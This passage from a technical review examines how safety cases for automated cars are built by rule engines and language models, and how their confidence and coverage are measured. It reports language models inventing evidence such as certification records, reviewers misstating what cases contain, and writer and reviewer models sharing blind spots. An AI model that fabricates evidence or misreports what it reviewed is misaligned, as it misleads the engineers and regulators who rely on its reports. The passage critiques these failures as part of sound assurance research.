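- Expand: if there is not enough, use the diagrams to find what the goal's function depends on, turn each of those components into a sub-goal, and join the sub-goals with AND or OR.
- Link: reuse a branch that the program has already completed elsewhere.

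If the program cannot find enough evidence for a sub-goal, it marks the sub-goal as "orphaned" and stops, because nobody can argue the top claim until new evidence arrives.

For the model car, the goal of keeping a safe distance expands into three sub-goals: detecting the car ahead, measuring its distance and applying the brakes. Detection depends on the camera, and measuring distance depends on the lidar. Braking depends on the distance and on an estimate of wheel slip, which depends on the wheel-speed sensor. If the leading car is moving, braking also depends on the follower's position, which depends on lane detection and therefore on the camera. After six rounds of expansion, every branch ends in evidence about a sensor.

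This is a weak argument, because the diagrams show only what a function needs in order to work. The obstacle detector needs the camera, so the branch about detecting the car ahead ends with tests of the camera. That branch would stay sealed even if the detector failed to recognise the car in a perfect image. The evidence store has a row for software tests of the detector, but the worked example does not use it. That row also assumes that the detector's weights "are correct", which is much of what a reviewer would want the tests to show.

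The generator also gives the top claim a confidence score. An expert scores the attributes of each piece of evidence. The lidar gets 0.8 for precision at up to 3 metres and 0.5 at 6 to 12 metres, and its software gets 0.8 if it is written in C++ and 0.5 if it is in Python. A formula combines these scores, using weights that the expert picks by intuition. The generator then passes the combined scores up the tree, taking the lowest score at each AND and the highest at each OR.

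Taking the lowest score ignores how modest doubts add up. Three independent sub-claims that each score 0.9 get a combined score of 0.9 instead of 0.73. Taking the highest score is worse in this example, because Ramakrishna and colleagues use OR to join the cases of a stationary and a moving leading car, and the follower has to be safe in both since it could meet either. If the stationary case scores 0.9 and the moving case scores 0.3, the top claim would still get 0.9.

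People still did much of the work. They linked each piece of evidence to a component, stated its assumptions, decided when it was sufficient and assigned the scores. They also translated the safety requirement into a formal claim. The paper's text requires the measured distance to stay above the safe minimum, but the printed formula reverses the inequality. The program would have built the same tree from either version, because it expands goals by following the component diagrams, not the formula. The tool was also unfinished, and its parts did not yet work together.

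### A parking system's safety case as a logic program

A more fully automated example is the parking car from the first section. In 2024 Sorokin and colleagues built part of its safety case with the Evidential Tool Bus, a framework that runs other software tools and records which claims their outputs support. *Resolute* (2014), which presents a related language, says the framework focuses on distribution and provenance, meaning that it logs which tools ran to establish a claim. The original version has not changed since 2016, according to *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024), but Beyene and Ruess later extended the work.

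The team first drew a GSN pattern and then rewrote it in Datalog, a simple logic language made of facts and if-then rules. Without their arguments, and with plainer names, the main rules are:

```
safe_parking_system :- sound_requirements, safe_components, safe_whole_system.
sound_requirements  :- requirements_validated, requirements_formalised.
safe_components     :- safe_perception, safe_planning, safe_steering.
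safe_whole_system   :- scenario_based_testing, security_monitoring,
                       runtime_monitoring.
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and", so under the first rule the parking system is safe if its requirements are sound, its components are safe and the system as a whole is safe. Each goal in the GSN diagram becomes the left side of a rule, with its sub-goals on the right.

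In the full version, each goal has arguments that pass files and settings from one step to the next. The testing goal has five arguments: the system, the formal specifications, the ODD, the scenarios found and the critical tests. A "mode", written +++--, marks the first three as inputs and the last two as outputs.

The tool behind this goal is OpenSBT, the search tool from DENSO's valet parking project. The user supplies a simulator, a scenario with a range for each parameter, a search algorithm, and a formula for scoring each run (Sorokin, Munaro and Safin, *OpenSBT*, 2023). The paper reports a test of the parking system's emergency brake in which a hidden pedestrian steps into the car's path. The test used nearly the same three parameters and two scores as the valet parking study in the previous section. A run counted as critical only if the gap between car and pedestrian was zero and the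 car was still moving, a criterion translated directly from the safety requirement.

The Evidential Tool Bus calls OpenSBT in four steps:

1. The logic engine works through the rules from the top down and from left to right until it reaches the testing goal.
2. A wrapper, a small program written for this tool, starts OpenSBT with the three inputs.
3. OpenSBT runs its search and returns the failing test inputs, along with recordings of how the car and pedestrian moved.
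4. The wrapper saves these files and adds the testing claim to a database of established claims.

If every goal succeeds, the engine returns the full list of claims, which together form the safety case. Otherwise it returns the sub-goal or tool run that failed, so an engineer knows which part of the argument lacks support. The tools can run on different computers. This suits a car whose parts come from several companies, because each supplier can keep its tool on its own computer and contribute only the evidence.

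### When a requirement changes

Esen and Liao describe a runtime monitor that raised an alarm when the parking system encountered an animal. The object detector usually missed animals because its training data contained none. The engineers could respond by adding animals to the safety requirement, which mentions only pedestrians.

The Evidential Tool Bus handles such a change by following the arguments of the rules. It always re-runs the goals that use the requirements directly, which are the validation and formalisation of the requirements and the two goals above them. It can stop there if the new formal specifications are identical to the old ones. Otherwise, it also re-runs the goals that use the specifications, such as safe perception and safe planning. Evidence that does not depend on the change stays in place.

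Sorokin and colleagues leave scenario-based testing off their list of indirectly affected goals, although their rule makes the formal specifications an input to it. They also leave out the two monitoring goals, for no clearer reason. Applied strictly, the rules would include all three. The omission matters for the animals because the old search looked only for collisions with pedestrians.

Changes are harder to catch when the testing rule's arguments don't record them. The rule identifies the system under test by its file path. If the developers retrain the detector and save it in the same place, the path stays the same, so a program that only compared arguments would not run the tests again. Adding a version number or a digital fingerprint of the software to the arguments would solve this. The rule also has no argument for the simulator's version, so correcting a sensor model in the simulator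 would not trigger new tests either.

ReASSURE, a later tool described in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), identifies the parts of a safety case that an update or a persistent alarm affects, then uses cost labels to decide which evidence to regenerate first. Loba and colleagues insist that the argument must never be invalid once the vehicle is in service. A company that followed this rule would have to finish regenerating the affected evidence before it released an update. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that this is hard to do at scale because of the volume of operational data, the computing needed to revise arguments automatically and the lack of common standards for the tools.

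### From "tested" to "safe"

The weakest step in the parking example is the testing claim. In the framework, a claim that the engine can establish "corresponds to an assurance claim with sufficient evidence". But the wrapper adds the testing claim as soon as OpenSBT returns its files, and neither the wrapper nor the rule checks what is in them. In the published demonstration, OpenSBT found critical (failing) tests, the framework stored them as evidence, and the wrapper still added the testing claim to the database. The next rule up uses that claim to conclude that the whole system is safe.

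On a charitable reading of its name, the goal claims only that someone carried out scenario-based testing, and the files support that claim. But the rule sets no limit on collisions, so the files satisfy it even though each failing test is a counterexample to the conclusion that the car avoids pedestrians.

The rule would not reveal a mistake in the wrapper either. The paper's wrapper takes both the specifications and the ODD from the same argument, which is probably a slip in a simplified listing. If OpenSBT still returned files, the claim would enter the database despite the mistake.

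Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They write that they did not show how confident OpenSBT is that a test is critical, or "that no further failing tests exist". They suggest adding a confidence score as another argument of the rule. An extra argument would only record the score, however. To affect the conclusion, the rule needs conditions that can fail, for example:

```
testing_supports_safety(System, Specs, ODD) :-
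    search_completed(System, Specs, ODD, Tests, Failures),
    failures_resolved(System, Failures),
    coverage_shown(System, ODD, Tests),
    confidence_stated(System, Specs, ODD).
```

Each failing test must be resolved by a repair and a passed retest, a change to the ODD that excludes it, or a signed decision to accept the risk. A program can check that every failure has one of these resolutions on record, and can run the retests itself. Checking that no failure is left unresolved requires negation, which basic Datalog lacks, so the check needs a wrapper or a richer logic language. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses a richer logic engine to analyse safety cases that include defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be wrong.

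The engineers have to repeat the whole search on the repaired car, not just the recorded tests, because a repair may work only for those tests and fail for a pedestrian walking slightly faster. The rule above enforces this if the value of "System" identifies a version of the software, because "System" must have the same value in every condition.

Changing the ODD is also easy to abuse. OpenSBT summarises the failures it finds as conditions, such as a car speed below 8.33 metres a second, and its developers suggest using these conditions to specify the ODD. A program can confirm that every known failure lies outside the new limits. Showing that the car will recognise those limits on the road and stay within them is harder, especially if they concern fog or lighting rather than the car's own speed.

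The safety case must show coverage. Otherwise, the easiest way to satisfy the rule is to search poorly for failures, because an empty list leaves nothing to resolve. A program can measure how much of the described scenario space the tests reached and compare the result with a target, but it cannot determine whether three parameters adequately describe a car park.

The "confidence stated" condition requires a number with a definite meaning, such as an upper limit on the rate of collisions per parking manoeuvre. A program can check the arithmetic, the number of runs and the software version. But engineers cannot get the number from a guided search like OpenSBT's. They would need a separate set of randomly chosen runs, and someone would have to judge whether those runs resemble real parking.

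These conditions would have changed the published result. The engine would have reported the testing goal as the failed step, because OpenSBT had found failures and nobody had recorded what became of them. That report would have been more useful than a complete safety case. People would still have to write the better rule, since Sorokin and colleagues note that engineers have to specify and validate all such rules by hand.

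### Putting numbers on confidence

The follow-up on the same parking system, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, criticises the 2024 safety case for not quantifying confidence. It quantifies confidence in the object detector using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The networks cover the detector's training data, the model's own uncertainty and the detector's testing. While the car drives, a program updates the confidence by entering the current weather, road type and speed into the networks. The team demonstrated this in CARLA. Experts set most of the initial probabilities, which simulation data can later refine. The networks do not cover OpenSBT's search, so they do not show whether more failing tests exist beyond those it found.

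One input is a "scenario coverage" figure for the training data, m = n_occurrences / n_total, where n_occurrences counts how often relevant scenarios appear and n_total is the number of samples. This measures how much of the data is relevant, not how many of the relevant scenarios it includes. Suppose ten kinds of scenario matter. A set of 1,000 images with 600 of one kind and none of the other nine scores 0.6, while a set of the same size with 50 of each kind scores 0.5.

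In the same paper, Esen and Liao use simulation results to learn the limits of the ODD automatically. Their example shows why somebody should check the output. They limit the parking car to 2.8 metres a second, about 10 kilometres an hour, but one learned rule puts speeds up to 43.79 kilometres an hour inside the ODD. For a car at 60 kilometres an hour in dry weather, two of the rules can contradict each other. A program could easily detect both problems, but an engineer would have to think of adding the checks.

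Other methods calculate confidence from counts of successes and failures. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do this for a detector of traffic cones. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

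The detector found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The team then added some uncertainty by hand to reflect doubts about, for example, the quality of the data set.

During a simulated drive, a monitor evaluates the detector in windows of ten frames. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Windows without failures slowly raise confidence in the claim, while a failure immediately moves some belief to disbelief. Herd and Heinemann chose this rule so that the safety case reacts quickly. Because the rule, as they state, departs from standard Bayesian updating, the resulting confidence value is more useful as a warning than as a probability.

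The monitor also counts a frame with no cones as a success. Ten frames of empty road therefore raise confidence that the detector finds cones, although there were none to find. This is the same mistake as treating an empty list of failures as proof of safety. The monitor would also be difficult to use on a real car, because it compares the detections with the cones' true positions, which only a simulator can provide.

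A single number can also hide differences between situations, as with the night images in the first section. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on a public set of driving images and counted how many of the people in them it found:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
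| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure looks precise because it is based on almost 25,000 people, but only 22 of them appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues treat that situation mainly as a gap in the data that calls for more testing, but it already looks like a weakness. If the true rate there were 65% and each person were an independent test, the chance of getting five or fewer out of 22 would be below one in 10,000. Several people may have appeared in the same picture, which would weaken this calculation somewhat.

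Keeping the situations separate helps only if the program correctly identifies which one the car is in. When the team deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the estimate for fog rose. Even a few misfiled results had a visible effect because there was so little real data.

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, instead check whether the current image resembles the training data. In their simulated convoy, each vehicle reads speed-limit signs with a neural network. A statistical test flags unfamiliar images, and a Bayesian network combines the flag with the vehicle's speed and its distance from the others. Without the flag, a misread sign could leave "fully safe" as the most likely state, at 42%. With the flag, the most likely state was a critical failure of the learned component, at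 54%, and the vehicle switched to a more cautious mode. The test also flagged some signs that the neural network had read correctly. The experiment concentrated on misread signs, so it does not show how often false alarms would occur in normal driving.

Engineers disagree about how useful such numbers are. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites critics who found that the inventors of these methods usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments, and that some methods give implausible results. Some of the 19 practitioners interviewed about the practice doubted that anyone can reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose Assurance 2.0 method includes probabilities, advise using them only for comparisons.

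A simpler measure is the number of defeaters the engineers have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that "seven out of nine" on this measure is not a probability, and that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The count also leaves out defeaters that nobody raised.

Numbers are most useful when later experience can contradict them. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, use the probability that a taxiing aircraft stays within a set distance of the runway's centre line. Engineers can compare that figure with the results of the next thousand runs, which they cannot do with a lidar score of 0.8.

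Numerical methods also take time. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated that applying one to a safety case of about 350 claims and pieces of evidence would take between 13 and 26 hours, depending on the method, with software that fills in sensible defaults. These estimates use assumed rather than measured times, including five minutes for each judgement about evidence. In the 13-hour case, people would spend about 11 hours judging 132 pieces of evidence, and better automation of the argument's structure would not reduce that time.

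## Writing and reviewing a safety case with language models

The programs in the previous section need design diagrams or hand-written rules to assemble an argument. A language model can work from ordinary documents and add claims that no template contains. The main attraction is less manual work. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) reports that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents. The main danger is that a language model can describe an invented test as fluently as a real one. An invented test in the safety case would make the fourth premise of the argument false, because the document would no longer report the evidence faithfully.

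### From a pattern to a draft

Odu and colleagues worked out a method with four steps:

1. An engineer rewrites a safety case pattern as a list of predicates, short formal statements that each record one box, one link or one blank.
2. The engineer adds facts about the system to the prompt, such as how it operates and what its tests found. The prompt can also include a pattern and a finished case from another system as an example.
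3. The model fills in the blanks and prints the case as an indented outline, which the engineer turns into a GSN diagram.
4. Researchers compare the result with a version that human experts wrote from the same pattern.

For the parking car, a small pattern in this notation could look like this:

```
Goal(G1, {System} does not hit a pedestrian in {ODD})
Strategy(S1, Argue over each kind of situation)
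Goal(G2, {System} stops in time in {Situation})
Assumption(A1, All relevant situations have been identified)
SupportedBy(G1, S1, 1)
SupportedBy(S1, G2, 2)
InContextOf(S1, A1, 2)
HasPlaceholder(G1)
HasPlaceholder(G2)
HasMultiplicity(S1, G2, 1 of *)
```

Curly brackets mark the blanks, and the number at the end of a link gives its depth in the tree. The last line lets the strategy have any number of sub-goals, one for each situation. Suppose the prompt reports 500 simulated runs with a pedestrian crossing in daylight and 300 at night, all without a collision. The model should then write two copies of G2 and link each to its own set of runs.

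Two lines in this pattern allow a safety case without evidence of coverage. A1 is the assumption that somebody has identified every relevant situation, and GSN does not require support for an assumption. The last line allows any number of situations, so a case with one situation fits the pattern as well as a case with fifty. Real patterns have the same weakness. For example, one that Odu and colleagues used for the security of a drone's collision avoidance system includes the assumption that all relevant threats are known.

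### What the GPT-4 experiments measured

The first experiments were simpler and used no patterns. In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023) first put 19 questions about GSN to GPT-4. Its answers averaged 1.44 on a scale from 1 (completely accurate) to 5 (inaccurate).

The team then had GPT-4 write safety cases for an X-ray machine and for a car component that recognises the state of the road from tyre noise. The prompt told GPT-4 to act as a safety case developer and stated the system and the objective. Four versions of the prompt included domain knowledge, the rules of GSN, both or neither. The team ran each version four times for each system, producing 32 safety cases. The expert-written safety cases used as the standard were small, with 9 boxes for the X-ray machine and 14 for the tyre-noise component.

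Three raters compared each result with the expert's version, on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The averages were 3.00 for the tyre-noise component and 3.38 for the X-ray machine, or "moderately correct". The team also calculated cosine similarity, which turns each text into a vector and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

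This gave 0.89 and 0.87 out of 1, which looks much better than "moderately correct". For the tyre-noise component, the prompt with neither domain knowledge nor GSN rules got the worst score from the raters (3.5) but the highest cosine similarity (0.90). The prompt with both got the best score from the raters (2.5) and a similarity of 0.895. Cosine similarity hardly changed even though the raters saw a clear improvement, presumably because any two texts about the safety of the same component share most of their vocabulary.

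The raters also judged whether the model's additions could reasonably have been in the expert's version. In one run for the X-ray machine, GPT-4 added a branch about compliance with safety standards and supported it with certification documents and training records. Sivakumar and colleagues count these as valid elements. But the prompt for that run contained no domain knowledge, so GPT-4 had no information about whether these documents existed. The branch is useful as a list of evidence to collect, but in a finished safety case it would be invented evidence.

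Odu and colleagues tested their pattern method on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo with four systems: the drone's collision avoidance system, an underwater robot, an infusion pump for pain relief, and an instant messaging server. They used a fifth system, which diagnoses eye disease, for the worked example. The table gives the median cosine similarity over five runs of GPT-4o. The last column gives the average score from two raters, who judged how reasonable the cases in the fourth column were, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

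| System | No pattern or facts | Pattern, no facts | Pattern, example and facts | Raters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| Underwater robot | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| Infusion pump | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| Messaging server | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 2.7 |

The pattern clearly helps. But for the drone, GPT-4o reached a similarity of 0.85 even though the prompt contained almost nothing about the system beyond its name. Much of the expert's version evidently repeats the pattern with the name filled in, so a high score there mostly shows that the model can copy a template. The infusion pump is a better test because its score depended heavily on the facts about the system. The raters' scores were only loosely related to similarity. They rated the messaging server slightly better than the underwater robot, although the server's similarity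 was much lower.

All the expert versions came out before the models' training cutoff, so the models may have seen them. The team rewrote the patterns in a new notation to reduce this problem, but the finished cases may still be in the training data.

Without a pattern, the models invented box types that GSN does not have, such as "Inference", and GPT-4o labelled evidence with half a dozen different abbreviations in a single case. With a pattern, they sometimes repeated a goal or left the template's markers in the text. The most serious failure for coverage was producing the wrong number of branches. The expert's case for the underwater robot has 24 boxes, while GPT-4o's has 42 and GPT-4 Turbo's has 18. GPT-4 Turbo included only one copy of a goal that appears three times in the expert's version. The pattern allowed any number of copies, so the draft still complied. If each copy had stood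 for a different kind of traffic situation, the draft would have omitted two of the three without breaking a rule.

Odu and colleagues conclude that a model should write the first draft and an expert should correct it. The models they used are now old. Newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with labels and branches, but better writing cannot supply a test result that is missing from the prompt.

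### Drafting for driving systems

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Odu's team later applied the method to Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. The safety case covers the component that predicts where other road users will go, and the version that Yu and colleagues later used in their own tests has 38 boxes and 41 links. Even a perfect argument for this component would not show that Apollo detects those road users.

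*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* provides safety case templates for cars that take instructions from a passenger. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as an order to reverse when somebody is standing behind it, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. A safety case needs both, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first template but be useless.

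The researchers used the patterns to build a case by hand for SimLingo, a driving model that runs in the CARLA simulator. They started from a hazard analysis with nine operating scenarios: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. Nearly all of these are manoeuvres of the car itself, and the list does not vary the weather, the other road users or the wording of the instruction. A language model that filled in a template from this list would produce nine tidy branches, and a reader could easily mistake the result for a complete case. It would have no branch for an instruction that two people would understand differently, although the researchers plan to add patterns for ambiguous and hostile instructions.

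The last step of their procedure is to search the system's documents for evidence for each of the lowest goals and attach it. As published, the procedure has no step for a goal without evidence. An engineer would notice the gap, but a language model told to find suitable evidence may attach the closest document or make one up. The rule-based generator from Vanderbilt marks such a goal as orphaned and stops, and a prompt for a language model should include an instruction to do the same.

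### Agents that look up the evidence

Some newer systems search a company's own documents before they write. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for cybersecurity compliance rather than driving. The product in the study is a wildfire monitoring system that has to meet the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act.

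The agent starts with one legal requirement and a short description of the product. It searches design documents, test reports and audit records, uses what it finds to refine the next search, and stops when it judges that it has enough. It then writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence, citing the source of each piece of evidence. Its instructions are to be explicit about gaps. The team ran the language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on its own computers so that no confidential documents left the company.

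The agent wrote 70 assurance cases for seven requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in them, 307 (86%) referred to a document. Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the other 49 as a useful sign of missing documentation, but the model may have invented some of them, and the count does not show which. The 307 references point to only 42 different sources. Twenty of those sources lack a file extension, so an auditor may have trouble finding some of them.

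The researchers state that this figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. A reference can lead to a real report that does not support the claim. For the parking car, an agent could cite a report on daylight braking tests to support a claim about braking at night, and the citation would count as a success.

To catch such errors, the team trained a small language model to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. On records from an independent auditor, the best version was right 88% of the time, but the test had only 24 examples. The product's owner, who was also one of the researchers, reviewed a sample of this version's decisions and judged only 42% of them technically correct. The other 58% were not necessarily errors, because "unsure" was also a possible answer. Even so, the two results are far enough apart that a company should not let this checker approve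 evidence by itself.

### Models that look for objections

Language models can also look for weaknesses in a safety case. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to propose defeaters, which are reasons a claim might not hold. In one of their examples, the claim is that a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission, and a defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate.

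The researchers prompted the model to act as an expert safety analyst and gave it one claim at a time, without any documents about the system. They used a case for the machine that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, with 61 claims and 103 defeaters from experts, and a small case for the drone's battery, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the experts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17.

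When the researchers asked the model for more objections about the battery, it produced five that they had overlooked and considered realistic. One was that the drone might use extra power by repeatedly dodging something, such as birds, which do sometimes attack drones. The model also produced repetitions and far-fetched ideas, including objections about budgets. The percentages measure how many of the experts' defeaters the model found, not how many poor suggestions an engineer would have to read to get them.

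The defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed challenged the assumptions behind claims. For one claim about the loss of a 10-megahertz signal in the collider, the experts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5 did not. Unstated assumptions often hide missing scenario classes too. For example, the claim "the detector finds pedestrians up to 20 metres away" relies on the assumption that the tests included every posture a pedestrian might have. Current models are much stronger than GPT-3.5 and may well question such assumptions more often, but this result does not show how often.

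Somebody also has to decide which objections deserve attention, and experts disagree about that. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' ratings of defeaters that a language model had written for an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The experts scored how well each defeater stated the flaw, its location and the reason for it. They gave the same score for the reason in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

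κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both experts gave most defeaters the top score, so pₑ was 57% and κ was about −0.02, slightly worse than chance. κ was 0.38 for the flaw and 0.44 for its location.

Rohlinger and colleagues instead trained a program to do the rating, using the defeaters on which the experts had agreed. It reached an average F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, of 0.84. But defeaters that both experts rated alike are probably easier to rate. The program's relevance ratings also depend partly on how similar a defeater's text is to the safety case. It could therefore underrate objections about situations the case never mentions, which are the kind that would reveal a gap in coverage.

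### Models that review a finished case

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review complete safety cases, including the Apollo and infusion pump cases. Each model checked whether a reader could follow the argument and whether the argument obeyed the rules of GSN, was complete and unambiguous, and gave sufficient reasons. The team tried a plain prompt, a prompt with step-by-step instructions, and the same instructions with a worked example. Five runs of every combination produced 960 reviews. One person rated all of them, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

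With instructions and an example, the models reviewed whether the reasons were sufficient and explained their objections in detail (scoring between 1.1 and 1.3 for being informative), but the objections were often not much help (between 3.0 and 3.55 for being useful). With the plain prompt, the advice was worse and often so general that it could have applied to any safety case.

The models also gave each case an overall mark. Their average marks were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but their agreement on individual cases was close to chance. This may be partly because agreement beyond chance is hard to detect when marks cluster around 3. Whatever the reason, a company could not use these marks to pass or fail a safety case.

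All four models sometimes made false statements about the case under review, such as referring to boxes that it did not contain. The infusion pump case has two goals labelled G3, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence when only one did. The models also missed some unsupported goals and some duplicate labels. In other reviews they criticised documents that the case cited, although they had not received them.

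In one review of Apollo, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the same operational test logs supported two separate goals and might not cover the situations relevant to both. This was a sensible concern about coverage, but DeepSeek-R1 did not have the logs, so it could not check whether anything was missing from them.

### Blind spots that writer and reviewer share

A company might use the same model to write its safety case and to review it. Suppose the writer leaves out an important kind of situation in 10% of drafts. If an independent reviewer misses 20% of these omissions, 2% of drafts still have one after review. If the reviewer learned from the same data as the writer and misses 80% of them, 8% do. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with Waymo's driver and Critic, which derive from one foundation model.

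None of the studies in this section measured the effect directly. Yu and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all missed unsupported goals and duplicate labels, which suggests that switching to another company's model is only a partial remedy. The writing and reviewing models also tend to read the same project documents, so neither will find a situation there that the engineers never recorded.

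Ikhwantri and colleagues used a separate language model to judge the decisions of their evidence checkers. They describe this judge as independent because it had not helped to generate the safety cases, but it belongs to the same Qwen family as the model that wrote them. A human expert accepted 50% of one checker's decisions and 17% of another's, while the judge accepted 11% and 39%, so the expert and the judge ranked the two checkers in opposite order. This shows that a model's approval can be a poor substitute for an expert's, but it does not measure shared blind spots, because the judge was not reviewing the safety cases themselves.

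### Which checks can find a missing situation

In the parking car example, a language model writes a safety case with branches for pedestrians who walk by day, who walk by night and who step out from between parked cars. It omits the child who sits behind a pillar, because the project documents do not mention one. Engineers can check the draft in several ways.

They can require every piece of evidence to point to a particular file and software version, and have a program confirm that the file exists and contains the stated numbers. This is the best protection against invented tests and out-of-date results. It would not reveal that the draft omits seated children, because the existing references are all correct and the draft makes no claim about seated children that would need one.

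A program can also check that every goal has support, no label appears twice and no argument is circular. Unlike the models in the review study, an ordinary program finds every duplicate label. But it treats a goal as supported whenever something is linked to it, whatever the evidence contains. It can detect a missing situation only if somebody gives it a list from outside the safety case, such as NHTSA's 37 pre-crash types, and requires a branch for each item. Even then, it cannot tell whether the list is complete. Expectations of formal methods should be modest. Odu and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of 20 proposals for formal assurance arguments, most of which offered no proof of their supposed benefits.

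A person who has to sign the safety case may know that children sit down in car parks, but this helps only if they think about car parks as well as the document. Yu and colleagues relay a warning that reviewers of long cases may check the presentation more than the argument, and a well-written draft probably makes this more likely. One remedy is for the reviewer to list the dangerous situations before reading the draft, then look for each one as they read.

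A language model can help with that list, as the attacking birds show. It should get a description of the car and its ODD but not the draft, so that the draft doesn't limit which situations it considers. Its suggestions may include the seated child. If it suggests nothing new, that is only weak evidence that the draft is complete, because the model may have missed the same situation as everyone else.

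Engineers could test any of these checks by deleting known situations from finished safety cases and counting how many deletions the check finds. None of the studies above did this. Even a perfect score would not show that the check can find situations nobody has thought of.

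## Coverage as a share of a described space

To check for missing situations, engineers need a written description to check against, which may be a set of parameters with ranges, a catalogue of manoeuvres or a list of crash types. The most common kind of coverage figure is the share of this description that their tests reached. Situations that the description leaves out do not affect the figure.

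### The volume ratio

Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, define coverage geometrically. They take a scenario space S with continuous parameters, each running from aᵢ to bᵢ, and discrete parameters, each with a finite set Qⱼ of possible values. The volume of the space is the product of the lengths of the ranges and the numbers of discrete values:

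V(S) = ∏ᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ) · ∏ⱼ |Qⱼ|

Coverage is the volume in which engineers have verified that the car is safe, divided by the volume of the whole space:

C = V(verified part of S) / V(S)

In the valet parking study described earlier, the car's speed has a range of 2.7 metres a second, the pedestrian's speed 1.5 metres a second and the pedestrian's starting time 5 seconds. The volume is 2.7 × 1.5 × 5 = 20.25. If engineers showed that the car was safe at every speed up to 1.65 metres a second, for every pedestrian speed and starting time in the space, they would have covered half of the volume.

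A mathematical proof can cover a whole region like this, but it needs a model of the car and its surroundings, and it holds only as far as the model matches reality. Most teams run simulations instead. Each simulation tests one concrete scenario, which is a single point in the space. Points have no volume, so by this definition any finite number of simulations covers exactly 0% of a continuous space.

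Zhao and colleagues get round this by giving each test a box. The box extends a "tolerable resolution" wᵢ to either side of the tested value of each parameter, so its volume is V₀ = ∏ᵢ 2wᵢ, and full coverage takes at least V(S)/V₀ tests. With resolutions of 0.05 metres per second for both speeds and 0.1 seconds for the starting time, the parking example needs 27 × 15 × 25 = 10,125 tests. Halving every resolution multiplies the number of tests by 8, or by 1,024 if there are ten parameters.

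Some of these tests are impossible to pass, such as one where a pedestrian steps out a metre in front of the car. For such boxes, engineers have to show separately that the collision was unavoidable.

The box method assumes that a car that passes at the centre of a box passes everywhere in it. Zhao and colleagues leave the box size to whoever sets the verification requirement, and expect, "optimistically" in their word, that the field will agree on one. But agreeing on a size would not make the method's assumption true. To show that it holds, engineers need a limit on how fast the danger can change from one scenario to the next.

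### How far one passed test reaches

A Lipschitz bound is such a limit. It states that the risk score f changes by at most L for each unit of distance d between two scenarios:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

If a test at x scores below the risk threshold δ, no scenario within the following radius can be risky:

r = (δ − f(x)) / L

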